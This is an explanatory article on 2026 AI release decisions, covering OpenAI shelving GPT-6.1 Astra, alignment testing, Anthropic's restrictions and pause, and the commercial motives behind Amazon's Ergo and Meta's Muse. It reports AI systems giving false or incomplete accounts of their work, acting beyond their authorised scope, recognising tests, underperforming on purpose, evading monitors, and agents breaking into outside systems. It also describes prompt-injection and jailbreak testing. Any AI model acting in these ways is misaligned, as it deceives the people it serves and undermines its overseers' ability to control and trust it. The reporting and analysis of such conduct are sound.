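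NTIA also recognised that its standard was hard to apply. Most research was on models that were already public, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. In July 2024 the agency recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them (NTIA, 2024). President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025.

The NTIA hoped closed models would give early warning of abilities that open models would probably develop later. Its *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* collected estimates of the delay, mostly between six months and a year and a half. The estimates from 2026 range from three to eight months, which leaves less time to act on a warning.

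The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is the most detailed recent proposal for open weights. Comparison with existing models is only one part of its assessment, because a comparison at release does not establish how much harm people could do after modifying the model. The framework sets a lower capability threshold for open models than for closed ones, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The threshold depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled user could make it do, and how well society could cope.

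The result places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile modification, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. Unlike the EU clause, this approach requires assessing the modified model directly, and the existence of an equally dangerous rival model is not enough to move a model from the red zone to the green.

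The framework sets no score thresholds between the zones, so a developer has as much room for judgement as under the Code. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models and would benefit from lenient judgements.

The amount of testing a model needs under the framework still depends on how it compares with closed models. Models beyond the closed frontier need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, those level with it need standard tests, and those well below it need only light measures. This is difficult to apply to Kimi K3, because its distance behind the best closed models at hacking would suggest light testing, but its lead over earlier open models would not. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether successive releases have raised the total risk, but set no limit on how far it may rise.

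## GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos: models held back by other evidence

The EU Code and OpenAI's policy allow a developer to relax some precautions when a comparable or more dangerous model is already available. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misled users about its work and overstepped its instructions. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos models earlier that year because of their hacking ability, and in November it paused general releases of new advanced models as a precaution.

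### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, came out on 3 September. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which reprints the original Wall Street Journal story, describes the new model as better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but gives no scores.

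Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that could be unsafe.

An agent asked to repair a program might upload the company's private code to an outside website to test it, which oversteps its authority. It might then report that it ran the test on the user's own computer, which is deception and makes the upload much harder to discover.

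GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. Many agent benchmarks reward only persistence. Terminal-Bench, for example, scores only the finished work, so a model gains nothing by stopping to ask permission. A more persistent model can therefore score higher and be less safe to leave alone with a company's files.

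Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions, investigate the cause of the problems and use further training to reward correct behaviour. The company did sell a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

OpenAI gave up a commercial opportunity by shelving the model. It announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has launched products before. But Jain's public explanation includes neither a rate of deception nor a pass mark. Her phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests the model failed narrowly, which outsiders can't check without those figures.

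### How alignment tests work

Alignment tests measure whether a model does what people want it to do, as opposed to how much it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the ones that the company used for the previous model. Tests of whether a model obeys restrictions generally follow four steps:

1. The testers give the model a task and a limit on how it may complete it, such as a warning or an automatic reviewer that can refuse an action.
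2. They make it tempting to break the limit. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model works on difficult problems from the hacking benchmark ExploitGym and comes across a honeypot, an opportunity to misbehave that the testers have planted.
3. They record everything the model does and what it tells the user.
4. A person or another AI model compares the record with the limit and with the model's own account.

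Other tests check for deception. One gives the model a broken search tool to see whether it reports the failure or invents results.

GPT-6 Astra did well on OpenAI's tests. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that the share of misaligned outcomes on a test of computer use fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

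Even a test of that size can't rule out rare failures. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without failing once, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A perfect record on 54,000 tasks would therefore be consistent with one failure in 18,000. At a million tasks a day, that is about 56 failures a day. GPT-6 Astra's record was not perfect, and real users also give a model work that differs from what OpenAI's employees give it. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

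The British government's testers at AISI reached a less favourable conclusion. GPT-6 Astra broke safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in their study, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a Vietnamese report based on AFP. AISI published the study on 28 September, the day OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Both results can be correct, since the tasks and rules may have differed. But OpenAI had described GPT-6.1 Astra's faults by comparing it with GPT-6 Astra, so if AISI's tests are closer to real use, matching GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is a lower standard than it appeared.

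A good result on an alignment test is also weaker evidence than a bad one. A model may behave well only because it recognises the test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could deliberately underperform without detection when testers told it to. These doubts don't apply when a model deceives people during a test, so GPT-6.1 Astra's bad results were a sound reason to hold it back.

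### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The next day it described its new safety procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company also wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

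OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

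Many of the changes respond to security incidents rather than to GPT-6.1 Astra. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days and has since built a system that can halt research models within 35 seconds. According to Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training OpenAI paused. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access.

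OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra launched days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

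Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision in 2026 | Released 3 September | Shelved 28 September | Released 17 November |
| Ability | OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity | Better at long tasks and writing, according to press reports | 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam |
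| Obeying limits | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, worse in AISI's | Worse than its predecessor | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests |
| Honest reporting | The standard for comparison | More deceptive than its predecessor | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles |

Leaving an obstacle out of a report resembles the dishonest reporting that helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may be less serious than a false account of what the model did. OpenAI may have reduced the problem to an acceptable level, or it may have accepted a level it would have rejected in September. Comparable numbers for GPT-6.1 Astra would show which of these happened.

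Mowshowitz argues that if a newer model only matches its predecessor's alignment scores, developers are falling behind on alignment, because newer models face harder situations and are better at recognising tests. OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model was better at evading monitors in some tests. The company added monitoring and other safeguards to the release, so its case for releasing the model no longer depends entirely on the model behaving well.

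### Restricting Claude Mythos

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because people might misuse it. AISI measured a large jump in hacking ability when the model appeared in April 2026. That ability can help defenders find weaknesses in software and help criminals exploit them, so Anthropic offered the model only to approved users, through a programme called Glasswing.

Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI and Google reached the same conclusion about their own best hacking tools, which they offer to approved users through similar programmes. Other customers therefore buy less advanced models than the ones these companies have. OpenAI restricts some of GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour instead of the whole model. The public can use it, but only a small approved group gets a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

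Vetting users would not have solved the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. Vetting keeps a model away from people with bad intentions, but an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides it still harms careful, honest customers. Such a model needs better training, close supervision or very limited permissions.

For a decision like Anthropic's, flaws found in real software are better evidence than public benchmark scores. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported, and the software's maintainers can confirm that it exists. But a count of these flaws doesn't show how many false alarms the model raised or how much experts helped it. Outsiders also have to wait for the details, because publishing them before users have installed a fix would help attackers.

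Restriction can serve a company's interests as well as public safety. It can give a model a reputation for power that few people can check. It also limits demand, which helps a company that is short of computing capacity. Max von Thun, the director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that many of the American companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he added that the companies are vulnerable to competition, which gives them a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. He was speaking about the industry in general, not about Mythos.

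AISI's tests partly address the publicity objection, since a government institute independently measured the jump in ability. They don't show whether computing capacity was short, and both safety and capacity could have influenced the decision. If a company waits for new processors before it widens access, that would suggest a shortage of capacity, while waiting for stronger safeguards or for defenders to repair their software would suggest a safety motive.

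### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Scripps News, which carried CNN's report, adds that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei called this six-week delay proactive and said no particular safety or security risk had caused it.

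The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to build computing systems that protect its models' weights from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, a delay meant to help prevent AI systems from building and improving their successors without human involvement.

GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on particular tests, so OpenAI could in principle show that a later model did better. Anthropic's reasons concern the pace of progress across the industry, and no benchmark score would show that safety work has caught up. That makes Anthropic's pause harder for outsiders to judge, since it could end in January whether or not safeguards have improved.

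Commercial motives are hard to separate here too. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and its market value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to about $1.3 trillion. Amodei acknowledged "costly delays". The cost makes it less likely that the pause was only for publicity, but it doesn't show that the pause was necessary or long enough.

### Evidence about people, attackers and incidents

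Alignment tests can't measure how much a model would help someone who wants to do harm. The most direct way to measure this is a controlled study, in which researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or only ordinary tools such as web search, then compare how many in each group complete a task. For dangerous subjects, the task has to be a harmless substitute that needs similar skills.

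Such studies need many people. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with the model and 12 succeed, while six of another 100 succeed without it. The model appears to have doubled the success rate. But the standard error of the difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.06 × 0.94/100)

or about 4 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of two points to a gain of 14. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 6% to 12%, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group. By the time they finish, the developer may have a newer model.

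Expert red-teaming is quicker. Specialists probe the model freely for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, and can follow up anything that looks suspicious. Their conclusions depend on who they are and what they try. On biology, OpenAI found little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in its own tests, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two experts judged the new model weak at thinking up threats.

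Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some of these tests and did less than its best. Differences between the tests could also explain the results. Either way, a developer that commissioned only one of these assessments might have misjudged how much more dangerous the new model was.

Tests of safeguards measure how often attacks get through. In prompt injection, a common attack on agents, someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. OpenAI reports that in an automated test, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of these attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of success against the older model and about 330 against the newer one. The improvement is large, but a program can easily make 330 attempts if nothing blocks it.

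OpenAI accounts for this persistence in its tests of jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's refusals. In one test, the attacker reads the model's answers and changes tactics, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt, up to a fixed limit. In another, half of the attacks come from a program that OpenAI did not use in training, so the model is less likely to have merely learned to recognise familiar tricks. Both tests leave out the filters that surround the public version of the model.

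Incident records show what models have done outside planned tests. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents broke into a service for distributing Ruby programs, a German coding forum, and Australia's Medicare system, and that agents posted users' images on photo-sharing sites in more than 50 cases. No score on an alignment test could offset these incidents, because the harm has already happened.

The number of incidents is still a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer with better monitoring will discover more of them, and calculating a rate requires knowing how many tasks the agents performed. Many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release and that had permissions ordinary users' agents may not have, so these incidents are stronger evidence about the company's controls than about the model it sells.

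### Outside reviewers and the US government

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra one day after signing the agreements, too soon for the results to influence the release.

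The reviewers can see internal material such as training data and unfinished versions of models, but they can't publish everything. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has a team of six for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of reviewers but notes that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators.

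OpenAI presents the reviews as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between leading AI companies and President Trump. Anthropic also signed, but Amodei wants to go further by requiring testing by government agencies or independent organisations and risk assessments that also cover models used only inside a company. CBS News reports that Trump has dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and described the fear that AI could endanger humanity as a "hoax".

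His administration had nevertheless intervened in releases before the accord. In June 2026 an executive order addressed the government's access to advanced models before release, and the government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In its public safety report, OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 models High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, but below its highest level for cybersecurity. It considered its safeguards sufficient for a worldwide launch, so the report does not explain why the first release had to be limited.

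State governments have relied more on incidents. California is suing OpenAI over what its attorney general, Rob Bonta, describes as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI should support the request because it has called for a slowdown.

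## Amazon Ergo and Meta's Muse: commercial reasons for opening or closing a model

OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos. Companies also open or close models to make money, and then use benchmark rankings to promote them. In 2026, Amazon published the weights of a large model of its own, Ergo, for the first time. That same year Meta, long the best-known American supporter of open weights, closed its leading model and then promised to open a later version.

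### What Amazon reported about Ergo

Amazon announced Ergo on 1 December at the annual conference of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The model has 1.1 trillion parameters and is meant mainly for programming and other long tasks. Business Standard reports that the licence lets people modify the model, redistribute it and use it commercially, subject to an acceptable-use policy.

Amazon's tests put Ergo first among US open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reported. But Mint notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on three of them (DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ProgramBench). Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% on DeepSWE and Ergo scored 74.2%. If the two models' results are independent, DeepSWE would need about 1,000 tasks for that 3.7-point gap to exceed the 95% margin of error.

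Ergo scored 65.4 on FMR-Bench, a held-out test that Amazon built from work in its own businesses. That put it ahead of K3.1 Pro but behind two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026) reports that Ergo beat both closed models on DeepSWE but lost to K3.1 Pro.

One possible explanation is that the developers of the open models trained more on tasks like DeepSWE's, which would fit Epoch AI's observation that open models do worse on private tests. Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro on FMR-Bench may have another cause, since Ergo could have learned from other Amazon code written in the same style as the test data. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI and chip work, said that Amazon had kept the test data itself out of training, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Learning Amazon's style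 would make Ergo more useful to Amazon's engineers, but not necessarily to other companies.

Amazon's choice of comparison model also affected how large its progress looked. Amazon estimated that Ergo was 19.6 times as compute-efficient on unseen code as the base version of Kimi K2, a 2025 model that Moonshot had since replaced several times. For K3.1 Pro, Amazon reported a different measure, the error in predicting unseen code, and Ergo's error was only 0.3% lower (0.1559 against 0.1564).

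### How the comparison group makes a model "first"

Ergo's rank depends on which models it is up against and on which test.

| Comparison group | Test | Ergo's position |
|---|---|---|
| US open-weight models | Seven coding benchmarks | First on all seven |
| Open-weight models from any country | The same seven | First or second on each, and behind K3.1 Pro on three |
| Ergo, K3.1 Pro, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | DeepSWE | Second |
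| The same four models | FMR-Bench | Third |
| Ergo and K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, December | Nine points behind (38 against 47) |

The index covers much more than programming, so Ergo seems stronger as a programming model than as a general one. Ergo also handles only text, while Artificial Analysis includes pictures in some tests for models that accept them. The picture questions in HLE-Diamond could explain at most 2.7 of the nine points, and only if K3.1 Pro answered all of them correctly and Ergo none.

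A company can choose which models to compare its own with. It can limit the group by any combination of country, openness, size, price and licence, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible groups. With seven benchmarks, that makes 224 rankings, and the company can call its model the best of its kind if it leads any one of them.

American developers had used the same comparison group before. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent American open-weight model, in a comment that Willison (2025) quotes, but ranked it behind DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B. That November, the start-up Deep Cogito advertised the best open-weight model from a US company. The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company"* reports that Deep Cogito built it by further training a DeepSeek model, so whether a model counts as American can depend on the definition used.

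A ranking of US open-weight models is useful to a customer that can't or won't use Chinese ones, but it leaves out closed American models. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored one point above K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index in October. If Meta had published the model's weights, Ergo would probably have trailed it on a general ranking of US open models.

*Amazon's bet that AI benchmarks don't matter* describes how Amazon played down benchmarks at its 2025 conference, when the previous version of its flagship model, Nova, stood 79th on LMArena's leaderboard. In 2026 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote that Ergo was "1 or 2 on benchmarks" among all open models, as quoted in Newsbricks' *Amazon launches Ergo, First Open-Weight AI Model, What's New* (2026). Amazon may have changed its mind about benchmarks, but its scores had also improved.

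### Testing Ergo for dangerous abilities

Coding scores provide little evidence about whether Ergo's weights are safe to publish. Amazon's safety framework sets capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for automated AI research. In January, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) published Amazon's evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite, a closed model, in these three areas.

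Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model* mentions assessments of harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy, but gives no results. None of these assessments tests whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. Press reports of the launch also don't mention worst-case fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

Amazon could have argued that opening Ergo would add no risk, since people could already download K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the general index. But Moonshot had removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, so Ergo could still be better at hacking despite its lower overall score. Settling this would require comparing the two models directly on dangerous tasks.

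At the same conference, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that GPT-6 Cyber was available through AWS, but only to eligible customers. Amazon was therefore selling restricted access to one model while giving away another that it could never withdraw.

### Why Amazon gave the model away

Amazon's stated reasons for opening Ergo are mostly commercial. Ron Diamant, a vice president in its chip division, said there was "a miss in the market" because no American company with Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's open models seem to contradict this, unless Diamant meant only models of Ergo's size and ability.

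Customers' worries about their suppliers are a more convincing reason to open a model. A company that uses a closed model sends its code and documents to a business that might one day compete with it. In WIRED Japan's *アマゾンの新AIモデル「Ergo」、オープンウェイトで中国勢に挑む*, DeSantis said some customers fear this and also fear depending on one supplier. Amazon calls the prompts, code and data that companies give away this way "context exhaust". Customers who run Ergo on their own machines keep them private.

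Some customers are also wary of Chinese models or worry about losing access to them. *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* (Moore, 2026) presents Ergo as an alternative in case the US government restricts Chinese models.

Ergo also helps Amazon sell computing. The smallest version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors and the full version needs 16, so many companies will rent the hardware instead of buying it. They can also pay AWS to run Ergo on Amazon's own chips, which produce more than 400 tokens a second. A faster mode, still in limited preview, produces up to 2,200 tokens a second with a new chip that Amazon launched the same day. Bezos used the launch to say people were "sleeping on" Amazon's chip business.

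Low prices are part of the appeal.

| Model | Weights | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo, on AWS | Open | $1 | $3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot | Open | $2 | $10 |
| Muse Wonder | Closed | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 | $20 |

Token prices can exaggerate the savings. In Amazon's tests, Ergo cost only 11% less per programming task than K3.1 Pro ($1.41 against $1.58), which suggests that Ergo used more tokens. K3.1 Pro may also succeed more often, and at the two models' DeepSWE success rates, each completed task would cost $1.90 with Ergo and $2.03 with K3.1 Pro. Ergo had a larger advantage in speed, taking 14.3 minutes per task while K3.1 Pro took 21.7.

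### Meta's change of policy

Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023. After Llama 4's poor reception in 2025, the company rebuilt its AI division and paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, whose head, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. The rebuilt division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that it was Meta's first model without open weights, and that independent tests showed it closing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

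Meta presented the closed release as temporary. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The Next Web (2026) gave a less flattering explanation, which was that a company trying to catch up doesn't want to show its rivals how its model works.

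In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. It had trained Glimmer on Muse Spark's outputs, a method called distillation. In an essay, Zuckerberg gave two main reasons for openness: a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and America needs open models that can compete with those of DeepSeek and Moonshot.

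Journalists and analysts suggested other motives. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) says Meta may have wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors. Openness would also distinguish Meta from those companies and give it an argument for government support. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* cites customers' rising AI bills and their desire for more control over their models.

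The promise applied to the best model Meta had in August. Two months later, Meta launched two better models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and sold access to both. Developers pay by the token for Wonder, while only subscribers to Meta's programming tool, who reportedly pay $50 or $200 a month, can use Wonder Full. KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* describes subscriptions as a way for Meta to earn money from its heavy spending on AI.

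| Model | Weights | Standing at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Open | Below older closed rivals on Chatbot Arena |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Closed | Closing the gap to the leaders |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Open | Small models for laptops |
| Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026 | Meta promised to open them | Meta's best, but behind OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Muse Wonder Full, October 2026 | Closed | 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points below the leader |

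Meta's choices fit the idea that it opens models that trail competitors and closes those that can compete. The original Muse Spark is a partial exception, since Meta closed it while still catching up. But five decisions are limited evidence, and other differences between the models could explain them. Glimmer is small and would earn little, while Wonder Full is probably expensive to run and supports a new subscription business.

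Safety could also have been a reason to keep Wonder closed. Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that Meta gave Wonder its strongest safeguards yet against help with weapons and cyberattacks, and some of these might not remain effective after an open release. Even so, the decision is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's argument two months earlier that a few companies should not control powerful AI.

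### Who gains from free weights

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, as with printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. AI models and computing are complements, so a company that sells computing can profit from a free model.

Whether a company gains by opening a model depends on what it gives up. Let *M* be its yearly profit from selling access to the model while it is closed, and *s* the share of that profit it would lose by publishing the weights. Let *G* be the extra sales of its other products that openness would bring, and *c* the profit margin on those sales. Opening the model pays if

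*c* × *G* > *s* × *M*

Suppose a cloud company has a choice of this kind for two models, one that leads its rivals and one that trails them.

| | Leading model | Trailing model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from selling access (*M*) | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Loss if it opens the model (*s* = 60%) | $600 million | $60 million |
| Extra computing sales (*G*) | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Profit on those sales (*c* = 20%) | $400 million | $200 million |
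| Net effect of opening | Loses $200 million | Gains $140 million |

These invented figures show why the same company might close one model and open the other. The leading model attracts more computing customers, but the company would lose too much revenue by letting others offer it. Few people would have paid for the trailing model anyway.

A chip maker with no closed model to sell has nothing to lose (*M* = 0), so it gains whenever a free model increases demand for its chips. Late entrants also gain, because they can use openness to win users and influence before they have much revenue to protect. Nolan writes that Llama gave Meta influence over other developers' work, though its rivals earned more by selling access.

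Companies that mainly sell access to closed models are the most likely to lose business to open ones. Once anyone can host an open model of similar quality, competition pushes its price towards the cost of the computing, and these companies have to offer something better or cheaper to keep their customers. Amazon also sells OpenAI's models through AWS, but if customers switch from those to Ergo, AWS still gets their business.

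The developer of an open model may also see others profit from its work. Deep Cogito, for example, built a product on DeepSeek's model and advertised it as American. The formula also leaves out the harm from misuse, which falls mostly on the public and so gives a company little commercial reason to withhold a model.

### Moonshot's near-frontier models

Kimi K3 is harder to reconcile with the idea that companies close their leading models. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch in July 2026, behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Moonshot AI had promised to publish its weights. K3.1 Pro came even closer to the top. Willison reports that it scored 55 in October, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which each scored 53. The October scores may not be comparable with K3.1 Pro's 47 in December, because Artificial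 Analysis changes the tests in its index.

Moonshot said it opened K3.1 Pro to help organisations defend their own software, but it also had commercial reasons. Many foreign companies would hesitate to send confidential data to a Chinese supplier, however well its model scores. If they can run the model themselves, they may still pay Moonshot for support or recommend it to others. In the formula's terms, the lost profit from those customers is small because Moonshot could not have earned much from them by keeping the model closed.

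Moonshot can also keep selling access after it publishes the weights. Both models are so large that few customers can run them themselves, though other hosting companies can compete for the business. Moonshot offered each model through its own service before releasing the weights, so it didn't face that competition at first.

A high benchmark rank makes a closed model more valuable only if the developer can turn it into sales. Meta has billions of users and can sell them subscriptions, while Moonshot has more to gain from being known for an open model that almost matches the best closed ones. That reputation depends on benchmark scores, so Moonshot has a strong incentive to choose tests that make its models look close to the leaders.

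### The dispute in Washington

The companies' views on government policy also tend to match their interests. Zuckerberg wants Washington to help American open models compete, and wrote that restricting access to foreign ones would not be "an effective solution". He also argued that American developers are at a disadvantage in obtaining training data and that policy should remove the barriers they face. Meta would benefit from that change whether or not it opened its models.

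Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both lobbied the government for help competing against large-scale distillation. If a rival can cheaply copy much of a model's ability, its developer has less time to recover the cost of building it. Anthropic's concern about copying can be genuine and also serve its commercial interest.

Limits on distillation and limits on open weights are separate policies. A government could stop companies from training models on Claude's answers while allowing anyone to publish a model trained in other ways. It could also restrict Chinese open models for security reasons, including those trained without distillation. But copies of K3.1 Pro are already on computers around the world, so a ban would mainly affect businesses that obey it.

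A ban on Chinese models would help Amazon by removing K3.1 Pro, which beats Ergo on three of Amazon's seven coding benchmarks, from the American market. Ergo could then become the best open model that American companies may legally use, even if Amazon didn't improve it.

Zuckerberg said he wanted American open models to be "the best globally". Being first among US models can't show progress towards that, because the ranking excludes the Chinese models they would have to beat. On the December index, Ergo was still nine points behind K3.1 Pro.
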